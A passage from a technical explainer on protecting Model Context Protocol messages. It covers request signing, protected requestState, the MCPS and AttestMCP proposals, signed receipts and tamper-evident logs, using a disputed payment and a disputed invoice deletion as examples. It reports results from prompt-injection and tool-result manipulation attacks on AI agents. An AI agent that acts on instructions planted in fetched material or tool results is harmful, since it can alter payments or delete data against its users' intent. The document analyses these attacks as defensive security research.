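The finance server can extend the check to the amount by marking that argument in the tool's description. Clients must then copy the amount into a header such as `Mcp-Param-Amount`, and the server must reject a request that has an amount in the body but no header for it. These headers can only carry text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, so a price like 99.50 must be sent as text or as a whole number of cents.

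If the gateway changes only the body, the finance server will now find 100 in the header and 1,000 in the body. But the gateway can change both to match, because the check uses no secret key. The check is meant to catch dishonest clients, such as the proposal's example of a client that puts another customer's ID in a header to get around a limit on its own traffic.

The proposal also forbids servers and gateways from trusting these header values in security decisions. They come from a tool call's arguments, which a malicious client or a misled model may have chosen. If a header names a customer account, the server must still check that the authenticated user may access that account.

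### State that the client holds

The July revision also lets a server store some of its own data with the client. Previously, a server that needed an answer during a call could request it while the call stayed open, as *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains. Now the call ends with the question, so the server may need another way to keep track of its progress. It can send a string called `requestState` with the question, and the client must return that string unchanged when it repeats the call.

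Suppose the finance server asks the employee to confirm a $100 payment and writes the payee and the amount in `requestState`. If the server later pays whatever amount the returned string contains, a hostile client can change the amount to $1,000.

The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) page therefore requires servers to treat `requestState` as though an attacker had written it. If the string affects permissions, data access or business decisions, the server must protect its integrity and reject it if the check fails. The page suggests using either an *HMAC* or *AEAD*. An HMAC is a short code computed from a message and a secret key, and nobody without the key can compute the right code for an altered message. AEAD is encryption that also detects changes. Either method is fairly easy to use here because the finance server both creates and checks the string, so only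 copies of that server need the key.

A client could still return a genuine string in the wrong place. To limit this, the server "should" include three more items in the protected string and check them when it comes back:

- the authenticated user, so nobody else can use the string
- a short expiry time
- an identifier for the original request, such as a hash of its main arguments

The hash prevents a client from getting approval for a $100 payment and attaching it to a call for $1,000. A client could still use the same string twice before it expires, so a server that needs to accept it only once must keep its own record.

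According to the Model Context Protocol's *request_state* documentation, the official Python SDK protects each outgoing string and verifies it on return. This covers the server's notes but not the employee's answer, which travels in a separate field.

### Signing an HTTP request

To detect the altered payment, the finance server needs a signature from Heron that covers the amount. *HTTP Message Signatures*, the Internet standard RFC 9421, provides a way to create one:

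1. Heron hashes the request's body and puts the hash in a header called `Content-Digest`.
2. It writes the parts of the request it wants to protect as a text in a fixed form, called the *signature base*.
3. It signs this text with its private key and adds two headers, one listing the protected parts and the other containing the signature.

For the $100 payment, the signature base might look like this:

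```text
"@method": POST
"@target-uri": https://finance.example.com/mcp
"authorization": Bearer (access token)
"content-digest": sha-256=:(hash of the body):
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@target-uri" "authorization" "content-digest");created=1796461500;expires=1796461560;nonce="v8Kq2LrT";keyid="heron-1"
```

The finance server looks up the public key for `heron-1`, rebuilds the text from the request it received and verifies the signature. It checks that the signature covers every required part of the request, hasn't expired and has a *nonce*, or one-time value, that the server hasn't seen before. Finally, it hashes the body and compares the result with `Content-Digest`.

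If the gateway changes the amount, the hash no longer matches the body. If it also corrects the hash, the signature fails. Backman and colleagues warn developers to compare the hash with the body, because the signature covers only the header containing the hash. They also advise testing with bad signatures, since a server that never checks signatures will accept every good one and appear to work.

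The fixed form is necessary because HTTP lets intermediaries make harmless changes, such as reordering headers or converting a request to another version of HTTP. But it can't allow for every harmless change. A gateway that compresses the body changes the hash and would have to add its own signature, so the finance server would be trusting the gateway again.

Signatures don't replace TLS, because they don't hide a message's contents. TLS also makes it harder for an attacker to capture a signed request and replay it.

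The standard leaves several decisions to each application, including which parts to sign, which algorithms to allow and how to find the signer's key. MCP's July transport rules don't specify any of these. A company that runs both Heron and the finance server could make the decisions itself, but a general-purpose client would have no information about the server's requirements.

### MCPS, a signature inside the message

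*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signature designed for MCP. The signature goes in an extra field of the JSON-RPC message, along with a nonce and a timestamp, so it also works over stdio, which has no headers.

Before signing, the sender puts the message into a *canonical form*, which has only one way to write any given data. Otherwise, two programs could write the same data differently. JavaScript, for example, writes the number 1.0 as `1`, while Python writes it as `1.0`. The receiver puts the message into the same form, verifies the signature with the sender's public key, and checks that the timestamp is recent and the nonce is new. Because the signature covers the canonical form, a gateway can change the spacing of the JSON without breaking an MCPS signature, although this would break `Content-Digest`.

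An MCPS signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. If (*r*, *s*) is valid for a message, so is (*r*, *n* − *s*), where *n* is a public constant. Anyone can therefore change a signature into another valid one without the key. A server that detected replays by comparing whole messages would treat a copy with the changed signature as new. Sharif's draft requires senders to use the smaller of the two possible values of *s* and servers to compare nonces instead of whole messages.

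The receiver gets the sender's public key from an *Agent Passport*, a credential that a *trust authority* normally signs. The draft defines five trust levels:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| L0 | none; includes passports that agents sign themselves |
| L1 | signed messages, and a passport from any trust authority |
| L2 | signed messages, and a passport from an authority the receiver trusts |
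| L3 | L2, plus signed tool descriptions and a check that the passport holder controls its stated web address |
| L4 | L3, plus authentication of both sides, a security audit and live checks for cancelled passports |

L1 might not stop the intruder at the gateway. Anyone can run a trust authority, so the intruder could obtain a passport, change the amount and sign the new message. Even at L2, the finance server has to check that the signature comes from Heron, not just any agent with a trusted passport.

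The intruder could also delete the signature, in what is called a *downgrade attack*. Because MCPS is backward-compatible, the request would then look as if it came from a client that doesn't support MCPS, and a server that accepts L0 would process it. The draft lets a server set a minimum level and reject anything below it. The client and server also sign a hash of the messages in which they agreed on a level, so they can detect changes to those messages. That helps only if the server requires a signature, so the finance server would have to reject every client without MCPS, which today means nearly all of them.

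MCPS is far from being a standard. Sharif posted it in March 2026 as an individual draft, with no working group or other formal backing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, and revised it in August. The revised text still lists WebSocket and an older HTTP transport among MCP's transports, although WebSocket isn't a standard MCP transport and the maintainers have deprecated the HTTP one. The reference implementation, CyberSecAI's *MCPS*, comes from Sharif's company, which has a patent pending. No major host is known to use it, and the July revision of MCP didn't add message signing.

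### AttestMCP and its experiment

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes an extension, AttestMCP, that uses HMACs instead of signatures. The client and server must share a secret key, so either can create a valid code. AttestMCP is mainly meant to help clients authenticate servers, so the finance server would learn little about Heron from it. Servers get certificates stating what they may do, and each message's code is tied to the server's identity.

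A shared-key code could still detect the changed payment if the gateway didn't have the key, but the paper doesn't explain how the client and server would agree on that key. Its replay protection can also fail, because clients accept messages for 30 seconds but store only the last 1,000 nonces from each server. If a server sends more than about 33 messages a second, the client starts to discard nonces before their messages expire, and an attacker can replay those messages.

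To test AttestMCP, Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on five MCP servers, one of which they built for the purpose. They adapted 710 scenarios from existing tests of AI agents and wrote 137 themselves. They ran the scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and gave these models equivalent tools without MCP for comparison.

| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
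|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in material the agent reads | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server influencing calls to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| A server sending its own prompts to the host's model | not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

AttestMCP added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each message, or 2.4 once the client had stored the server's certificate. Computing the HMAC took 0.3 milliseconds, so the delay is a weak argument against checking messages.

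The fall from 52.8% to 12.4% is almost no evidence about message integrity. The attacker in these tests controlled a server or planted text in material a server fetched, and didn't change messages in transit. A malicious server can attach a valid code to a malicious result. AttestMCP also labels prompts from servers and restricts data flow between servers. Maloyan and Namiot credit these two measures with the largest improvements, but didn't test them separately.

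The 8.7% figure is also doubtful. AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user before data passes from one server to another, and elsewhere the paper reports a 31.7% attack success rate under that setting. It reports 8.7% for a stricter setting that blocks all such transfers. Agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks under the stricter setting, compared with 94.2% under ordinary MCP. The main results may therefore describe a version of AttestMCP that many users would find too restrictive.

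The experiment assumes that users read every prompt carefully, and it didn't include attackers trying to get around AttestMCP. The models are also old, and the July revision deprecated the feature that lets servers send prompts to the host's model.

### When developers write their own protection

Without a standard method, developers who want more protection than TLS provides have to build it themselves. In December 2025, Yan and colleagues published a study of how well MCP developers handle cryptography in general, covering 9,403 servers from GitHub and several MCP directories. Their program translated code from several programming languages into a common form and traced how data such as keys moved through it. It then checked for eight kinds of mistake, such as a key written into the code.

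Only 720 servers contained cryptographic code, and 142 of these (19.7%) had at least one mistake. The most common was encryption without integrity protection. In one widely used mode of encryption, changing a bit of the encrypted text changes the same bit of the decrypted text. The characters "1" and "9" differ by one bit, so an attacker who knows where an amount appears in a message can change an encrypted 100 to 900 without the key.

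The researchers confirmed all 142 cases by hand. They also checked 100 servers that the program had cleared and found mistakes in five. It is unclear from the paper whether this sample came only from servers with cryptographic code. If it did, the program probably missed about 30 servers. If it came from all the cleared servers, the program may have missed more than 400, compared with the 142 it found.

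By the study's counts, 60 of the 245 servers with cryptographic code in the Smithery directory had mistakes, or about 24%. The abstract's description of Smithery as having "42% insecure servers" is misleading, because 42% is Smithery's share of all the servers with mistakes.

The study covers any use of cryptography in a server, including tools that encrypt files for users, so it can't show how many servers protect MCP messages, or how many do so badly. A server with no cryptographic code may also be safe, because TLS usually runs in other software. In one example of a homemade check, a server for deploying software sends a code made from a secret key and the current time. Yan and colleagues criticize it for using MD5, an outdated hash function. The code also doesn't cover the command, which a better hash wouldn't fix. Someone who intercepted a request could attach the same code to a different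 command for as long as the timestamp remained valid.

### Is TLS enough?

Message signing is mostly unnecessary when Heron connects directly to the finance server and nothing in between decrypts the traffic, because TLS already detects any change in transit. A signature would add little protection against outsiders, and it would require managing keys and sharing a record of nonces across all the server's copies. It also wouldn't stop an attacker inside Heron from altering the payment before Heron signed it.

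Large deployments may not usually use direct connections, though. The routing headers exist because companies use gateways and load balancers. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* presents the headers as an improvement for gateways, which previously had to parse the body of each request. A company can reasonably trust a gateway that it runs itself, just as it trusts the finance server. It should still use TLS between the gateway and the server, so that another machine on its network can't alter the decrypted requests.

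Signing is most useful when another company runs the gateway and a changed request could do serious harm. A payment service could require signatures from the few clients allowed to move money, without requiring them for its read-only tools. It would have to agree with those clients on what to sign, and reject unsigned payment requests even when the token is valid.

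## Whether a caller can later deny a request

A signed request may still matter long after the server has acted on it. Suppose one company runs Heron and another runs the file store. In June, Heron's operator finds that last year's invoices are missing. The file store's operator says Heron requested the deletion at 14:12 on 3 March. Heron's operator denies this and suspects a fault in the file store. They take the dispute to an arbitrator who trusts neither of them.

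*Non-repudiation* is evidence that would help the arbitrator decide. One of the definitions in NIST's *non-repudiation* glossary entry, taken from the US standard for digital signatures, requires that a third party can verify both the integrity of the data and its origin in "a specific entity in possession of the private key". NIST's guidance on managing keys makes a weaker claim, that a signature helps to "support a determination by a third party" of who signed. The weaker claim is more accurate, because Heron's operator can deny any request, and the evidence only affects whether the arbitrator believes the denial.

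Three related ideas are easy to confuse with non-repudiation:

- Authentication convinces only the file store, at the moment of the call.
- Logging records what happened, according to whoever keeps the log.
- Accountability means being able to trace an action to someone who must answer for it. A company can often do this internally with logs that it trusts.

*Non-repudiation*, an explainer from the engineering association IEEE, adds that the evidence must convince someone who wasn't present and trusts neither party. This requirement separates non-repudiation from authentication. Non-repudiation can protect either side. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial equipment, distinguishes proof for the recipient that the sender sent the data from proof for the sender that the data arrived.

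### What the file store's operator can show

The operator's log has an entry for the deletion, with Heron's name, the employee's ID and the time, but the operator could have written that entry in June. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, warns that whoever runs a log can silently alter or omit entries. The entry may also be an honest mistake, since Heron's name may come from `clientInfo`, which is not an authenticated identity (*From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, 2026). The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists impersonators who corrupt audit trails among the threats specific to MCP.

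A saved copy of the access token adds little evidence that Heron made a particular request. If it is a bearer token, Heron sent the same one with every search that hour, and the operator or anyone else who copied it could have attached it to a request that Heron never made.

A shared-key code, such as the HMAC that Maloyan and Namiot add to MCP messages, shows that someone with the key created it, but the arbitrator can't tell whether that was Heron or the file store. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) acknowledges this limit for a gateway that checks an HMAC on each user's messages. The gateway also issues receipts as QR codes. It rejected all 25 forgeries made with the wrong key, but that test doesn't cover forgery by the gateway's operator, who has the right key. A recording of the HTTPS traffic has the same limit as a shared-key code, because both ends hold the keys that TLS uses to protect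 the data.

A DPoP proof, which the file store can't forge, shows that someone used Heron's key for a POST to the file store's address at about 14:12. It doesn't cover the request's arguments, so the file store's operator could attach the proof from a genuine search to an invented deletion request.

A signature over the whole message closes that gap. Sharif gives this as one reason for MCPS, because the recipient of an ordinary MCP message can't prove afterwards who sent it. The file store's operator would need to keep or obtain four things:

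1. the exact request, including the tool, the arguments and the intended server
2. Heron's signature over that request
3. a reliable record that the public key belonged to Heron's operator on 3 March
4. evidence from outside the file store of when the signed request existed

The arbitrator can then check the signature without help from either company.

The key record is easy to neglect. Heron's operator may have replaced the key by June. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) tells verifiers to look up the signer's current keys, and acknowledges that a genuine receipt can become unverifiable once the key that signed it is no longer listed. Somebody must therefore keep the old keys, and it shouldn't be the file store's operator alone, because that operator could add a false key under Heron's name.

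### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that someone used Heron's key, but that person may have stolen it. Sharif lists stolen agent keys among the threats that MCPS doesn't defend against.

An outside timestamp helps when a thief uses a stolen key after its owner has cancelled it. Suppose Heron's operator discovers a theft on 10 March and cancels the key. On 12 March the thief signs a deletion request and dates it 3 March. If an independent timestamping service or public log first received the request on 12 March, the arbitrator has good reason to reject it. For the keys of online services, *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes comparing the cancellation date with the time the log recorded the request and ignoring the time the signer wrote in it.

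The rule doesn't help with a theft that nobody has noticed. Until 10 March, the thief's signatures look the same as Heron's. The companies could agree in advance that each is responsible for its key until it reports a theft. Such an agreement would settle who pays, though not who signed, and would make a convenient claim of theft in June much less useful.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the employee wanted the deletion. A malicious document may have misled the model, or the model may have taken "archive" to mean "delete". Heron would sign the request either way. To investigate, the arbitrator would need the employee's instructions and the material the model had read, and only Heron's operator is likely to have them. Even complete records of the model's inputs and outputs wouldn't reliably explain why it produced a request to delete the invoices.

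Adding a statement such as "the employee confirmed this" to the signed request doesn't solve the problem, because Heron can sign a false statement. *PCM* (2026) tested several ways of checking messages between agents. One type of signed envelope caught some replayed messages but missed every message with false content, because the sender had signed that content.

### Whose key should sign

| Signer | What the signature could show | Main difficulty |
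|---|---|---|
| Employee | a device holding the employee's key approved these arguments | someone must be present to approve |
| Host | a particular program or installed copy sent the request | malicious code inside the host can sign too |
| Organization | the company's systems sent the request | it doesn't identify the employee or agent |
| Agent | the software running one agent sent the request | each agent needs a separately protected key, and somebody must keep records of those keys |

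For a dispute between companies, the organization's key is probably the most useful. The file store's operator has a contract with a company, which can pay for the damage, and one key record is easier to maintain than 200. Heron can include the agent's name in the signed message. That name is only Heron's statement about itself, but Heron's operator would have trouble disowning it later.

A separate key for the invoice agent helps show that the agent made a request only if other parts of Heron can't use the key. The software around the model signs the request, and the model holds no key, so even an agent's signature isn't evidence of what the model "intended".

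The employee's signature comes closest to showing what a person wanted, but it has to cover the action taken. In Kodathala's system, the user's key authenticates what the user typed, and each later tool call must refer to the latest authenticated message. If the employee typed "clear out what we don't need", the key authenticates that sentence but not the model's decision to delete the invoices. To approve that decision, the employee would have to see the folder's name and sign the deletion itself. Requiring this is reasonable for the few actions that nobody can undo, but not for every search.

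Several signatures from the same company are weaker evidence than they seem. If Heron's planning agent and invoice agent both sign, but one operator controls both keys, the arbitrator still has evidence from only one company. xkumakichi makes the same point about receipts with two signatures, and adds that even two independent signers can agree on a false record.

### Logs that reveal changes

A *hash-chained log* makes it harder to rewrite history. In Kodathala's gateway, each entry's hash covers the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents:

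hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ entryᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means the values are joined. If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes, and the hashes of all later entries no longer match.

Whoever controls the log can recalculate the whole chain after an edit. Kodathala notes that only a copy of the latest hash, kept where the operator can't change it, would expose this. If the file store's operator had sent that hash to an outside service every evening, the arbitrator could confirm that the deletion entry existed by the evening of 3 March and wasn't invented in June. The operator could still have written a false entry on 3 March, so the log can't replace Heron's signature.

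Some logs arrange their hashes in a *Merkle tree*, combining them in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The operator can prove that one entry is in the log without revealing the others. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a proxy for MCP, adds a signed receipt for each tool call to such a tree. In a public *transparency log*, independent witnesses also sign the root, so the log's operator can't replace it unnoticed.

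None of this shows that a log is complete. An unaltered log from Heron's operator might contain no deletion only because Heron never recorded it. Figuera points out that the operator of a public log can similarly answer a search with ten genuine entries and withhold ten more.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes an MCP host that already uses a hash-chained audit log in production.

### Receipts from the server

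The client may also need proof that the server received a request. Suppose Heron does order a deletion, because a former customer has asked the company to erase their records. A year later the records are still there, and the file store's operator denies receiving the order. Heron's signed copy shows that Heron wrote the order, but not that the file store received it.

A *signed receipt* would show that. The file store signs a statement containing a hash of the request, the result and the time, and Heron keeps it. If the file store's operator later denies the order, it must explain why the file store signed the receipt. *VCT* (2026), a system for chat transcripts, has both the user's device and the server sign each deletion, so that neither can later deny it.

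Receipts also make it harder for a dishonest server operator to misreport a request later. If the file store signed a receipt for deleting one folder, its operator can't easily claim that Heron had asked it to delete two. But a receipt for a search at 14:12 doesn't prove that Heron sent no deletion request at 14:13. To protect against a false claim that it did, Heron's operator needs an agreement that the file store will carry out only deletion requests Heron has signed. The file store's operator would then have to produce Heron's signature or accept responsibility for the deletion.

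Figuera's system, Sello, is one of the more fully described designs. A service that receives an agent's call would do the following:

1. It checks the access token, which contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner.
2. It carries out the call and writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs it.
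4. It sends the receipt to a public log, where the owner can find it by a hash of the token.

Figuera designed Sello for owners who don't trust the company that runs their agents. That company can't forge the service's signature on a receipt, but it and the service could agree to lie. A missing receipt could mean either that the agent did nothing or that it used a service that doesn't issue receipts. Services also have little reason to take part, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

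Other designs give the signing key to someone else, which changes what a receipt can prove. Farley's draft describes a proxy between the agent and the MCP server that signs each decision to allow or refuse a call. If Heron's operator runs the proxy, the proxy's receipts are only Heron's account of events. In xkumakichi's draft, the agent that made the call and the party that delegated the task to it both sign. The tool server doesn't have to sign, so a receipt with two valid signatures may contain nothing from the file store.

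Figuera compares Sello with seven other designs and credits only Sello with having the receiving service sign. That seems unfair to Signet, a project for MCP, because Figuera describes its MCP server as signing responses with its own key.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tested software for checking receipts that the receiver signs. The 2,000 test cases included missing receipts, bad signatures and receipts for the wrong message. The software accepted 500 and rejected 1,500, exactly as the researchers had specified in advance. The test can't show whether a real server would issue honest receipts.

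Signing takes little time. *CATP* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' actions on a local machine, reports much longer times than the others, but its times cover whole commands, including a fresh check of the audit log.

| System | What the researchers timed | Median time | Size of a receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figuera's Sello | creating a receipt | 0.45 ms | 467 bytes |
| Figuera's Sello | verifying a receipt | 0.28 ms | 467 bytes |
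| *PCM* | verifying a message with two different programs | 0.80 ms and 1.22 ms | not applicable |
| *CATP* | issuing a receipt | 183.6 ms | 977 bytes |
| *CATP* | verifying a receipt | 174.4 ms | 977 bytes |

Figuera ran Sello on a laptop with a simulated log, and none of these figures includes the time it takes to send a record to a public log. A server could send the record after answering the client, so the user wouldn't have to wait. Kodathala's figure of at most 0.03 milliseconds covers only the decision to allow or refuse a call, so it isn't comparable.

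### When ordinary logs are enough

A company that runs both Heron and the file store may not need signed requests, because it has no outsider to convince. Reliable logs that neither team can edit are usually enough, and they are much easier to maintain than signing keys for every client.

The NSA reports that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal details. It recommends that logs include hashes of results where feasible.

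Since the July 2026 revision, companies also can no longer use a session ID to connect their records of related calls. Nwodo and Garg recommend adding a trace ID, which follows a task from one system to the next, to every audit record. They warn against relying on the traces themselves, since systems typically keep only a sample, and only briefly. Their audit record also includes the chain from user to agent to program and the reason for each decision. A gateway should keep its own record of the calls it refuses, because these never reach the tool server's log.

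Internal logs are weaker evidence when the suspect is an administrator who can edit them, or when a regulator or insurer later questions the company's account. Sending a daily hash of the logs to an outside service is a simple precaution in these cases. Full signatures make more sense when two companies could blame each other for an expensive mistake.

Lasting proof also reduces the privacy of the people in the records. If an employee uses Heron to search for documents about sick leave, a signed request could prove years later that the company's system made that search for that employee. Sharif warns that such evidence may conflict with privacy rules in some countries and may have legal consequences for the companies that keep it.

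Replacing the arguments with a hash gives only limited protection. Anyone with a list of employees can hash each name and look for a match, as xkumakichi's warning about guessable values implies. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the value stays secret until a dispute arises. Encrypting receipts protects their contents, but in Sello the public part still shows which service signed and which receipts belong to the same token.

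Kodathala's gateway can erase a message's encrypted contents without breaking the hash chain, because the chain depends on hashes of the contents. But those hashes remain, so someone could still test guesses about the contents against them. The gateway also can no longer show an arbitrator what the erased message contained. The file store's operator could reduce both problems by requiring signatures only for deletions and other serious actions, and by destroying the evidence once the dispute period ends.
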